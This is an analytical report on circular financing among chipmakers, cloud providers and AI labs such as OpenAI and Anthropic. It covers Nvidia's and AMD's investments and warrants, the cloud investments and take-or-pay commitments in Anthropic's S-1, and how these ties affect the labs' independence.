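# Circular financing between chipmakers, cloud providers and AI labs, and what it does to the labs' independence

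## What circular financing is and who takes part

Circular financing is an arrangement in which a supplier funds a customer that spends much of the money on the supplier's products. In the simplest version in the AI industry, a chipmaker buys newly issued shares in an AI lab, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that trains leading general-purpose AI models. The lab uses the cash to rent computing capacity from a cloud company, which buys the chipmaker's chips to provide it. Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, forms such a loop with OpenAI and CoreWeave, a company that rents out Nvidia's chips. Nvidia already held shares in both companies when *Nvidia's $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question* (Kahn, 2025) traced these connections.

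Suppose Nvidia pays a lab one dollar for a dollar's worth of its shares. At this point Nvidia has swapped one asset for another and sold nothing. The lab then pays the dollar to a cloud company to rent a dollar's worth of computing. Chips are the most expensive item in an AI data centre, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), so this example assumes that 60 cents of the rent goes on chips and 40 cents on buildings, power, staff and interest. Nvidia now reports 60 cents of sales. Its gross margin (the share of sales left after the direct cost of the goods) was 74.8% in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, so the chips cost it about 15 cents to make. Nvidia ends up with about 55 cents less cash, shares that it bought for a dollar, and 60 cents more revenue to show investors.

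Actual loops are less simple, because a cloud company often buys the chips first with borrowed money and repays its lenders from the rent. Nvidia's backing makes that borrowing cheaper. Kahn reported that startups building data centres had paid interest as high as 15%, compared with 6% to 9% for a company like Microsoft, and that OpenAI and CoreWeave could borrow at rates nearer Microsoft's once Nvidia backed them. One dollar of Nvidia's money can therefore lead to several dollars of chip orders. NewStreet Research, a Wall Street firm that Kahn cited, estimated that every $10 billion Nvidia invests in OpenAI leads to $35 billion of chip purchases and lease payments.

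### Who takes part

Four kinds of company take part in these deals. They trade compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power that labs use to train and run AI models, whether the labs own or rent them.

| Participant | Examples | What it sells | Its part in the financing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Nvidia, AMD | AI chips | Buy shares in labs and neoclouds, guarantee debts and rent, give customers warrants (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price) |
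| Large cloud providers, or hyperscalers | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle | Rented compute, among many other services | Buy chips; Microsoft, Amazon and Google also hold stakes in labs |
| Neoclouds | CoreWeave, Nebius, Lambda, Nscale | Mainly rented AI chips | Take the chipmaker's money, borrow more and buy its chips |
| AI labs | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI | AI models and products built on them | Take suppliers' money and promise to buy their compute |

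Few of these companies play only one role. Google rents out compute, designs its own AI chips with the chip company Broadcom, trains its own models and owns part of Anthropic, which competes with those models. Nvidia has agreed to rent its own chips back from CoreWeave and Lambda, so it is both their supplier and their customer. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to chart all such ties in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. Their automated search of more than 13,000 public documents found about 9,700 organisations. They treat the industry as a network because a chain runs from top to bottom and can't represent loops. Their map omits private deals, so it is much more useful for showing which connections exist than for adding up the money.

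The large cloud providers are still the biggest buyers of chips. Of Nvidia's $107.6 billion of data-centre sales in the quarter to 25 October 2026, $60.1 billion came from them and $47.5 billion from neoclouds and from industrial and other business customers, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Sales to the second group grew faster, by 195% in a year.

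### Why labs need the money and suppliers have it

AI labs commit to buying compute years before they have the customers to pay for it. *Is there an AI bubble?*, Francis's online tracker of the deals, uses Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing to put the company's purchase commitments and leases at $895 billion, nearly all for compute. Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter was $17.0 billion, so the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at the current rate. About half falls due before the end of 2030, or roughly $110 billion a year on average, while current revenue is $68 billion a year, from which the company must also pay its staff. Anthropic can meet these commitments only if its sales keep growing fast or someone else advances the money.

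Ordinary investors will provide some of the money, but only up to a limit. By 10 November 2026, OpenAI had raised $11 billion of a funding round it first set at $30 billion, according to Francis. According to the Financial Times' *Nvidia's chips may be novel, but its 'circular financing' isn't*, suppliers provide money mainly because companies like OpenAI would struggle to raise enough in the market for the computing they think they need.

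Suppliers, meanwhile, have more cash than they can easily spend on their own business. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in net income in a single quarter. In the nine months to 25 October 2026, it spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares, nearly twelve times as much as in the same months of 2025, and still had $61.2 billion for buying back its own shares (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months*). High margins also make losses on these investments easier to recover. If Nvidia lost a dollar invested in a lab, about $1.34 of additional chip sales would cover the loss, while a manufacturer with a 10% margin would need $10.

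The cloud providers are also very profitable, but their free cash flow (what remains after investment) is shrinking quickly, and they are borrowing more to keep building. Their share of investment-grade bond issues worldwide has risen from below 1% in 2024 to 10%, according to *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026). Some of the money they pass to labs is, in effect, borrowed.

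### Vendor financing, round-tripping and ordinary investment

Vendor financing is credit or other funding that a seller gives a buyer so that the buyer can afford the seller's goods. Planemakers, telecoms equipment companies and department stores have long offered it. Most circular financing in AI is a form of vendor financing, but it can differ from a department store's credit card in two ways. The money may pass through a third company before it returns to the seller, as it does when a lab rents from a neocloud. The seller also often buys shares in the buyer instead of lending it money. Unlike a lender, a shareholder is not owed repayment or interest, but it gains if the lab prospers and may get a say in how the lab is run.

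Round-tripping differs from circular financing and, in its pure form, is fraud. Companies make matched transactions without economic substance so that both sides can report sales. *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (Smith, 2025) gives the example of two startups that secretly agree to buy advertising on each other's websites. Both report higher revenue although neither has earned anything, so an investor who looks only at sales overvalues them both. Global Crossing, a fibre-optic network company that went bankrupt after the dot-com bubble, did this on a large scale by paying other companies for services while they agreed to buy equipment of exactly equal value from it. Such deals produce nothing beyond the paired payments, whereas the Nvidia loop also produces a building full of chips, on which a lab trains models that it sells to outsiders.

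An ordinary investor in a lab, such as a pension fund, makes money only if the lab's shares rise or pay a dividend. A supplier-investor, which sells compute to the lab and also holds its shares, notes or warrants, earns on the sale as well, so it has different reasons to favor or oppose the lab's spending. A pension fund would worry if the lab bought twice the compute it needed, because the waste would reduce the value of its shares. A cloud provider with a stake in the same lab would lose on the shares but collect more rent, and might make a net gain. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that spending discipline "disappears entirely" when investor and vendor are the same party. The incentive is real, but "entirely" goes too far, since OpenAI's difficulty in filling its funding round suggests that outside investors still push back.

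### The dispute over the label

The word "circular" came into common use in September 2025, when Nvidia agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI and OpenAI agreed to fill the resulting data centres with millions of Nvidia's chips. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Nvidia Fuel $1 Trillion AI Market With Circular Deals* (2025) reported that critics objected at once. Two weeks after the Nvidia deal, OpenAI signed a similar one with AMD.

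Smith sorted the complaints into two kinds: that the deals inflate revenue and so mislead investors, and that they tie the fortunes of all the companies together. He treated the first as a question of whether the deals are round-tripping or vendor financing. The Financial Times argued firmly that they are vendor financing. It described the transactions as "back to back" rather than circular because Nvidia's investment need not go straight into chips, the customer gets nothing for free, and Nvidia ends up with both the revenue and a stake in a company.

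Huang, who was then Nvidia's chief executive, went further in September 2026 and denied that the deals were circular at all, because Nvidia puts "a little bit of money in, and a lot of money comes back". NewStreet's ratio partly supports him, since if $3.50 comes back for each dollar Nvidia invests, others must have supplied at least $2.50. But Huang did not address the critics' worry that those others might not have paid without Nvidia. Jay Goldberg, an analyst whom Kahn quoted, compared Nvidia to parents who co-sign a mortgage. The parents may never pay anything, but the bank would have refused the loan without them.

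The economist Paul Krugman, whom Smith quoted, worried that some apparent revenue was "the same stock of money going in circles". James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that a real cynic could accuse Nvidia of "generating their own demand". Nvidia bought $58.1 billion of shares in other companies over nine months, equal to 27% of its $212 billion revenue in the six months to October 2026. Even if every dollar had returned as a chip order, direct recycling would explain less than 27% of nine months' sales. The true figure is surely lower, since some of the money went to companies that buy few chips or none. Guarantees and cheaper loans have the opposite effect because they increase orders, but no published figure shows by how much. The $60.1 billion of sales to large cloud providers doesn't settle the question either, because those companies buy chips partly to serve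 labs they have funded.

The two camps are closer than their wording suggests. The Financial Times itself wrote that Nvidia's cheques let customers buy more than they could otherwise afford, which is most of what the critics allege. They still disagree about whether the labs' own customers will eventually pay enough to justify the extra chips. If they do, the arrangement will look like well-judged vendor financing. Otherwise, part of the demand will turn out to have been Nvidia's own. The term "circular financing" fits either outcome as long as it doesn't imply fraud. Some writers do include a motive in the term. Cen and colleagues' example is a ring of companies that invest in one another to inflate market value. Nvidia's arrangement fits that description badly because the money returns as orders for chips.

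### How large the arrangements are

The best total comes from International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff, who reviewed 14 publicly disclosed deals since 2023. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), published in October, reports that these deals exchanged about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments. The funding covers about 68% of those commitments, and the remaining $450 billion has to come from the labs' customers or new investors.

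In April 2026 the IMF described the effect of circular financing on financial stability as "modest currently". By October it listed the deals among the factors that could worsen a fall in AI share prices. It called the danger "wrong-way risk", meaning that a supplier's stake in a customer loses value just when the customer stops ordering.

On 25 January 2026, Nvidia's balance sheet showed $35.1 billion of shares and other securities in listed and unlisted companies. By 25 October the figure was $109.7 billion, according to webindia123's *NVIDIA's investments in other companies surge to USD 109.7 billion, revenue doubles* (2026). Nvidia's stakes in its customers are worth less than this, because the total includes holdings such as its shares in the chipmaker Intel. Nvidia has also made $118 billion of credit guarantees and $32 billion of commitments to neoclouds, and has not yet had to pay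 out either in full.

Announced or reported sums can be much larger than the amounts later invested or guaranteed. The $100 billion that Nvidia announced for OpenAI in September 2025 was an upper limit, and the Financial Times counted an investment of $30 billion in 2026. Francis notes that reports in July 2026 put Nvidia's financing for OpenAI at $600 billion, but the guarantee signed in August was for $105 billion.

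### What independence means for a lab

A lab's independence is its ability to decide on safety, releases, suppliers and public positions without deferring to those who fund and supply it. No company has this completely, because any lab with shareholders or large customers has people to please, even without investment from Nvidia or Amazon. When suppliers invest, one company may be the lab's shareholder, cloud provider and chip supplier at once. Cen and colleagues observe that dependence on scarce inputs such as compute gives power to whoever controls them.

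Whether the money limits a lab's independence depends on three things, and a lab can be tightly bound in some respects but not others.

- **Who can overrule the lab?** This is a matter of votes, board seats and contract clauses that require an investor's consent.
- **What does a delay cost it?** Labs often sign take-or-pay commitments, promises to pay for a set amount of capacity whether or not they use it. A lab that holds back a model for another three months of safety tests still owes the rent, and does without the income that the model would have brought in.
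- **Can it change supplier?** A lab may have written its software for one company's chips, or signed for years of one company's capacity. Lock-in is the situation in which changing would cost so much that the customer stays even when a rival is better or cheaper.

A founder who controls every vote may still have to release models on schedule to pay for compute. Even if a lab has several suppliers, all of them may be investors in it. Anthropic buys compute from both Amazon and Google, and both own shares in it, so moving work from one to the other still leaves it dependent on a supplier that is also an investor.

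## Cloud providers that buy shares in the labs they host

The oldest form of circular financing in the AI industry involves only two companies. A cloud provider invests in a lab, and the lab commits to renting computing power from that provider for years. The provider gains a large customer and a stake in that customer's future value. Microsoft and OpenAI set the pattern in 2019. Amazon and Google later made similar deals with Anthropic, and Amazon has since made one with OpenAI.

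A provider can pay for shares in a lab with cash or with cloud credits, which are vouchers for its own services. The lab can spend cash on salaries or another company's chips, unless the contract forbids it, but it can spend credits only with the investor, so their full value returns as usage. Credits can also be a cheap way to buy shares. If a provider spends $600 million on chips, buildings and power to supply computing with a list price of $1 billion, it gets $1 billion of shares for $600 million. This discount exists only while the provider has idle machines. When customers are waiting for capacity, the provider could have sold them the computing it gives the lab, so credits cost it about as much as cash.

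A cash investment can work much like cloud credits if the contract controls how the lab spends it. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, studied AI labs' partnerships with Microsoft, Amazon and Google in a January 2025 report. They found terms that required labs to spend a large portion of the investment on the investor's cloud.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

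Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. It invested again in 2021, and in January 2023 it announced a multi-year investment that news outlets put at $10 billion. Microsoft's commitments totaled $13 billion, of which it had paid $11.6 billion by the end of September 2025. Semafor, a news site, reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the $10 billion, and that a significant portion took the form of computing purchases instead of cash.

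OpenAI soon wanted more capacity than Microsoft would build for it. In January 2025 Microsoft exchanged its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's capacity for a right of first refusal, which required OpenAI to offer it new orders before going elsewhere. Microsoft gave up that right too in October 2025, when OpenAI needed its consent to turn OpenAI's profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft ended up with about 27% of the new company, then worth about $135 billion, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI has since sold new shares to other investors, so Microsoft's percentage will have fallen unless it bought some of them.

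AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts roughly $300 billion of AI compute contracts for Microsoft, and that one promise makes up most of the total. It is unclear how firm the promise is, because OpenAI has no public filing of its own and most of its contracts on the AIStockWire ledger have no disclosed cancellation terms.

OpenAI promised to spend $250 billion on Azure, about $19 for each dollar of the $13 billion that Microsoft committed from 2019 to 2023. OpenAI made this promise at least partly in exchange for Microsoft's consent to the restructuring and the freedom to buy elsewhere, so the ratio doesn't measure the return on Microsoft's investment.

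### Amazon and OpenAI

Amazon was among the companies that gained from OpenAI's new freedom. In November 2025 OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion at the start and the other $35 billion conditional. OpenAI in turn added $100 billion of spending over eight years to its AWS contract, bringing its total commitment to $138 billion. Anthropic has promised Amazon another $110 billion, which matches AIStockWire's count of $248 billion across both labs.

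Amazon reported with its results for the first quarter of 2026 that OpenAI had also agreed to use about two gigawatts of capacity built on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, starting in 2027. (One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Much of the rent a lab pays a cloud provider for Nvidia chips ends up with Nvidia, but when a lab rents Trainium, Amazon keeps the chip designer's profit as well as the cloud provider's.

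If Amazon pays the full $50 billion, OpenAI will have promised it $2.76 for each dollar invested. If only the first $15 billion is counted, the figure is $9.20. The deal therefore looks like a heavier subsidy when one includes the money Amazon has promised but not yet paid.

### What Amazon and Google have put into Anthropic

Much more is public about Anthropic, which listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Before its initial public offering (IPO), it had to file a registration statement, known as an S-1. It filed the S-1 on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November.

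Totals for Amazon's investment in Anthropic differ because some stop at 2025 and others include money that Amazon has announced but not yet paid. Amazon's report for the second quarter of 2026 gives $18 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Amazon bought $8 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares of the borrower, between 2023 and 2025. It added $10 billion of non-voting preferred shares in the second quarter of 2026, in two purchases of $5 billion. Counting everything that Amazon announced in April 2026, which AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists as $5 billion at once and up to $20 billion more, brings the total to $33 billion. But by the end of June, Amazon had paid only $5 billion of that $20 billion, and the other $15 billion remained available for Anthropic to draw.

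Google had invested about $23 billion in Anthropic before the IPO and bought another $10 billion of shares alongside it, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that the $10 billion counted against Google's earlier promise to provide up to $20 billion on request. Anthropic got the cash sooner and without conditions, but can now ask Google for only $10 billion more.

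Each investor attached different conditions to the money it still has to pay. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon's $15 billion becomes available in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic meets agreed milestones for computing capacity. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors), drawing on Amazon's quarterly report, describes the milestones as deliveries that Amazon makes. If Amazon's deliveries are the trigger, the money arrives at about the time Anthropic's bills for the new capacity begin, and Anthropic cannot speed it up. The offer expires 30 months after the listing, in May 2029.

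Google's remaining money depends on conditions in some of Anthropic's compute contracts with third parties and on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. Anthropic can ask for the money until December 2030, but Google can defer payments tied to the revenue targets. Anthropic has told investors that it has historically exceeded those targets. Outsiders can't judge how demanding they are because Anthropic blacked them out in the contracts it published, along with the amounts of capacity that trigger Amazon's payments (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If Anthropic's sales fell sharply, its bills would stay the same, and Google could hold back its money just when Anthropic had the most trouble paying them.

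When one of Amazon's notes from Anthropic matures, Amazon can take repayment in cash or deduct the sum from what it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements. Amazon buys Anthropic's models as well as hosting them, so Anthropic could in effect repay a loan by receiving less for its own products.

After the IPO and a concurrent private share sale, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's outstanding stock and Google 13.4%, before a small dilution from extra shares sold to the public. None of these shares carries a vote on general matters. At the IPO price of $83, Lichtenberg put the stakes at about $161 billion and $147 billion. Amazon also holds notes that it cannot yet convert because its agreement with Anthropic caps its ownership at 12%. That cap presumably uses a wider count of shares than the 14.6% figure does, for example one that includes staff options. If Amazon waived the cap and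 converted everything, it would own 23.6% of the company. Any new Amazon money that the cap prevents from becoming shares will stay on Anthropic's books as interest-free debt.

### What Anthropic has promised the clouds

According to the amended S-1 of 2 November, Anthropic must buy at least $121.3 billion of services from Google. Its minimum is $110.0 billion at Amazon and $44.9 billion at Microsoft. These minimums total $276.2 billion, about 31% of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure commitments (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). All three are take-or-pay commitments. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference, subject to some adjustments.

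Anthropic can leave any of the three contracts if the supplier commits a serious breach and does not fix it. It can also cancel parts of the Microsoft contract that cover capacity Microsoft has not delivered. Falling demand does not entitle it to cancel. Its contracts with SpaceXAI, the AI business of SpaceX, are much easier to leave. Spending under them could reach $120.5 billion, but either company can withdraw on 90 days' notice once the non-cancellable periods end in January and March 2027.

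The promises have tended to grow. Microsoft's was $30 billion when the companies announced their deal in November 2025. Google's minimum rose from about $114.5 billion in the first S-1 to $121.3 billion a week later, after Google and Anthropic amended their contract in October. Neither figure includes a separate plan to use Google's AI chips, called TPUs, between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic estimates that the plan will cost $125 billion to $150 billion, and several companies, including Google, will supply the capacity.

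### The investments against the promised spending

Anthropic has not published a yearly schedule for the three minimums, so the table spreads each one evenly over the months of its contract. This probably overstates the early years, since the providers are still building much of the capacity. The table leaves out the separate TPU plan.

| Period | Amazon invests | Minimum due to Amazon | Google invests | Minimum due to Google |
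|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | $8.0bn | None under this contract | Up to $13bn | None under this contract |
| 2026 | $10.0bn | $7.3bn | At least $20bn | $12.4bn |
| 2027 to 2032 | Up to $15bn in all, by May 2029 | $11.0bn a year | Up to $10bn in all, by December 2030 | $16.5bn a year |
| 2033 to the end of the contract | None agreed | $36.7bn in all | None agreed | $9.6bn in all |

In 2026 the two companies put at least $30 billion into Anthropic, which owes them minimum payments of $19.7 billion that year if its commitments are spread evenly. From 2027 it owes them about $27.5 billion a year, and all the money it can still draw from them would cover about eleven months of that.

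Over the full contracts, Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon $6.10 for each dollar Amazon has invested so far, and Google $3.70 for each dollar Google has invested. The two companies have invested $51 billion, or 22% of the $231.3 billion Anthropic has promised them. That share would rise to 33% if Anthropic drew all the remaining investment available from them. At least two-thirds of the money must therefore come from customers, lenders or other investors, whereas in fully circular financing the suppliers would provide all of it.

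Microsoft's total investment is harder to determine. The company agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and was one of seven companies that together bought $26.0 billion of shares in the private sale (Anthropic, 2026). Google, AMD and Broadcom paid about $13.5 billion of that, which leaves $12.5 billion for Microsoft, Nvidia, the memory maker Micron and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. Microsoft has therefore invested at most about $17.5 billion, compared with its $44.9 billion contract.

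These ratios set a ceiling on how much of the promised spending the clouds could be funding. They cannot show whose money paid for what, because Anthropic keeps its investors' money and its customers' money in the same accounts. The importance of the clouds' money has also changed over time. Zinner reports that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic about double its revenue in the first half of 2025, so investors, not necessarily the clouds, had to cover at least half of that cost. A year later, the cost had fallen to 55% of revenue. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 58%, or $9.9 billion, and revenue from customers could have covered all of it.

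*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, so on balance it had used only about $10 billion of investors' money. Amazon and Google had invested $41 billion between them before the IPO. Even if every dollar Anthropic used had been theirs, about three-quarters of their money would still have been unspent. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the complaint, that the clouds are paying themselves. It is weaker evidence about the next few years. Commitments of $70.7 billion fall due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than a year of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. But its existing cash plus about $117 billion from the share sales would cover those commitments more than three times over.

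The ratios also don't capture the effect Goldberg had in mind when he compared Nvidia to parents who co-sign a mortgage. Other suppliers may have signed some of their contracts with Anthropic because Amazon and Google backed it, even if Anthropic never spends their money.

### The case for the arrangement

Compute has been scarce, and a lab that doesn't reserve it in advance pays heavily. Demand for Anthropic's products took it by surprise in 2026, and it scrambled for deals with SpaceX, Google and others, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter and had an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. Capacity it had booked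 earlier improved its finances, because revenue grew faster than the cost of that capacity, and the compute bill fell from twice revenue to about half of it.

The provider also needs certainty, because data centres take years to plan and build. Amazon can hardly design several generations of its Trainium chips around a customer that might soon leave. Anthropic has arranged to use up to five gigawatts of those chips. With a long contract, Amazon knows how much to build, and Anthropic knows what hardware it will have for training.

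These are reasons for long contracts, but they do little to explain why a provider should own part of the lab it hosts. A provider that builds for one young company takes a large loss if the company fails, and earns nothing extra from ordinary rent if the company becomes one of the most valuable in the world. A stake compensates the provider for that risk. It also gives the lab money that it may be unable to find elsewhere, though Anthropic needed this far more in 2023 than it does now. In November 2026 it raised $91.6 billion from the public in a single offering, and suppliers still bought another $26 billion of shares, so a shortage of willing investors can no longer be the main explanation.

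### The case against it

Lina Khan, who opened an FTC inquiry into these partnerships when she chaired the agency, told the news site Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. Anthropic concedes part of this in its prospectus, warning investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors" and calling the resulting conflicts "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

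A cloud provider that owns shares in a lab has a conflict of interest, because it can profit when the lab overspends on its services. Suppose Anthropic rented $1 billion of Amazon capacity that it did not need, and its market value fell by the same amount. Amazon would lose $146 million on its 14.6% stake, but would still come out ahead if it made more than 14.6 cents of profit on each dollar of rent. AWS has made over 30 cents in recent years. Amazon could lose far more if the waste made investors doubt Anthropic's future. A fall of just 1% in Anthropic's share price would cost Amazon about $1.6 billion, more than the entire $1 billion of rent.

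Cloud providers also decide who gets capacity when there is too little. Anthropic warned that they may put their own needs first, or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Amazon, for example, has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, has promised Trainium capacity to both, and sells its own Nova models in competition with theirs. If a chip shipment is delayed in 2027, Amazon will have to decide which lab waits. Its stakes in the two companies and the terms of its contracts with them will affect that decision, and neither lab will see everything that Amazon has agreed with the other.

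The contracts also put most of the risk of a slump on the lab. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its cloud bills stay fixed. The minimums for the three clouds together average about $34 billion a year, half of Anthropic's revenue at its current pace. These sums are small for the providers. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, calculated that each commitment's yearly value equals 4.1% of revenue for Google's parent Alphabet, 2.1% for Microsoft and 1.5% for Amazon. Anthropic would struggle to replace even one of the three at short notice, though any of them could absorb the loss of its business.

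## Chipmakers that pay customers in shares and warrants

When a cloud provider invests in a lab, the money comes back to it as rent. Chipmakers get the money less directly, since a lab usually rents chips that a cloud company has bought. To encourage those purchases, Nvidia pays cash for shares in labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic. AMD, its much smaller rival, instead gives large customers warrants that let them buy AMD's own shares for almost nothing.

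AMD could not have afforded Nvidia's method on the same scale. It had $13.1 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. Under its first plan for OpenAI, Nvidia offered $10 billion for each gigawatt of data centres. At that rate, AMD would have needed $60 billion for the six gigawatts of chips it wants to sell OpenAI. Issuing new shares takes no cash, but it leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company.

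### Nvidia's 2025 plan for OpenAI

On 22 September 2025 Nvidia (2025) announced a letter of intent with OpenAI. OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed", which the analyst firm Constellation Research read as $10 billion per gigawatt. The first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026. The companies expected to settle the details within weeks, but the plan never became a final contract.

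Analysts at UBS estimated that a gigawatt of data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. Nvidia's $10 billion would have covered at most a fifth of the total, leaving OpenAI and its partners to find the other $40 billion to $50 billion. They would have needed much of it before Nvidia's money arrived, because Nvidia meant to pay as the systems were deployed.

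To OpenAI, the plan looks much like a price cut. OpenAI, or a cloud company working for it, pays Nvidia $35 billion and Nvidia pays OpenAI $10 billion, so the net cash cost is $25 billion, or 29% less. But Nvidia also receives OpenAI shares, so the size of the discount depends on what they turn out to be worth. If they become worthless, Nvidia has sold its chips at 29% off. If they keep half their value, the discount is 14%. If they are still worth $10 billion, Nvidia has sold its chips at full price and made an ordinary investment. If they double in value, Nvidia has in effect charged 29% more than the list price.

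Nvidia had good reason to prefer an investment to an actual price cut, because it could help one customer without changing its list price. After a price cut, other customers would have demanded the same reduction, and 29% off all its data-centre sales would have cost Nvidia about $31 billion in the quarter to October 2026 alone.

### If OpenAI would have bought the chips anyway

The calculation so far assumes that the investment causes the sale. At Nvidia's recent gross margin of about 75%, chips sold for $35 billion bring in about $26 billion of gross profit. If OpenAI could not have bought them without Nvidia's $10 billion, Nvidia ends up about $16 billion ahead even if the shares become worthless. If OpenAI would have bought them anyway, Nvidia would have earned the $26 billion without investing, and worthless shares would leave it $10 billion worse off. The "discount" would then have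 produced no extra sales, and Nvidia's return on it would depend entirely on OpenAI's share price.

The truth is probably between these cases. If the shares become worthless, Nvidia breaks even if its money causes about 38% of the purchases, because 38% of $26 billion is about $10 billion. If the shares keep half their value, it breaks even at 19%.

Outsiders can't observe how many Nvidia chips OpenAI would have bought without Nvidia's money. OpenAI needed a lot of compute and few chips could compete with Nvidia's, so it probably would have bought many of them anyway. Nvidia's chips were also scarce, so a gigawatt sold to OpenAI might only have displaced a sale to someone else. But OpenAI did not have the money to build as fast as it wanted, and it had other suppliers to turn to. It signed with AMD two weeks after the Nvidia announcement, so the letter of intent did not stop it from buying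 elsewhere, although the letter named Nvidia as a "preferred" partner.

### The share purchase that replaced the plan

In February 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy $30 billion of OpenAI shares in a funding round that Amazon also joined. The round valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money, so Nvidia would get a little under 4% of the company. OpenAI said at the time that it would use three gigawatts of Nvidia capacity for running models and two for training them. At UBS's figure per gigawatt, Nvidia would collect about $175 billion from those five gigawatts. Its investment equals 17% of that sum, compared with 29% under the letter of intent.

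The change in terms matters more to OpenAI than the percentage. Under the letter of intent, OpenAI would have received nothing until it deployed Nvidia's systems. Cash from a share sale comes without that condition, and OpenAI can use it to pay staff or rent AMD's chips. Nvidia gave up some influence over what OpenAI buys, though it has since tied its support to particular data centres again by guaranteeing OpenAI's leases.

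### Nvidia's investment in Anthropic

Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. In the same deal, Anthropic made its original commitment to Microsoft's cloud and agreed to take up to one gigawatt of capacity built on Nvidia's systems. Anthropic could thus use Nvidia's money to rent capacity from Microsoft, which could use the rent to buy Nvidia's chips. If Anthropic uses the whole gigawatt, Nvidia would get about $35 billion of sales for its $10 billion investment, the same ratio as in the original OpenAI plan.

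Nvidia's investment seems more likely to have made a difference with Anthropic, which already ran much of its work on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, so Nvidia was competing for business that might otherwise have gone to those rivals. Nvidia invested despite a public dispute with Anthropic over chip export controls. A year later it bought more shares in the private sale that accompanied Anthropic's IPO. It paid at most about $12.5 billion there, which brings its total investment in Anthropic to at most about $22.5 billion across the two deals.

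### How AMD's warrant to OpenAI works

AMD issued its warrant on 5 October 2025, the same day that OpenAI signed an agreement to buy its chips. The two companies describe it in the contract as "a material inducement" for OpenAI to sign and an incentive to make large purchases. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), the notice it filed with the US securities regulator, gives the terms. OpenAI can buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, or $1.6 million for all of them. It earns this right in batches, and each batch has to pass several tests:

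1. OpenAI, or another company buying for it, must purchase enough AMD chips. The first batch requires delivery of one gigawatt of AMD's MI450 chips, and the whole 160 million requires purchases of six gigawatts.
2. AMD's share price must reach a target, which rises to $600 for the last batch. AMD's shares must also meet separate performance thresholds.
3. OpenAI must meet certain technical and commercial conditions before it can use the batch.

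Once a batch of shares has vested, OpenAI can pay for it in cash or accept slightly fewer shares. At a share price of $484, it would give up about 3,300 of its 160 million shares to cover the $1.6 million owed on the whole warrant. It can then sell the rest, although it needs AMD's consent before knowingly selling to anyone on a list of restricted buyers. If OpenAI spends the proceeds on more AMD chips, the money for those chips comes from the investors who bought its AMD shares.

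OpenAI has promised to buy only the first gigawatt. It has until 5 October 2030 to earn the other batches, after which AMD cancels any that remain unearned. To collect everything, OpenAI and its partners would have to buy roughly 1.6 gigawatts a year from now on. AMD can also cancel the unearned batches earlier if it ends the supply agreement because of a serious failure by OpenAI.

Purchases by cloud companies count towards the total if OpenAI has authorized them. A cloud company might therefore borrow money to buy the chips and rent them to OpenAI, while OpenAI receives the AMD shares. AMD would in effect be paying OpenAI to rent from cloud companies that buy AMD chips.

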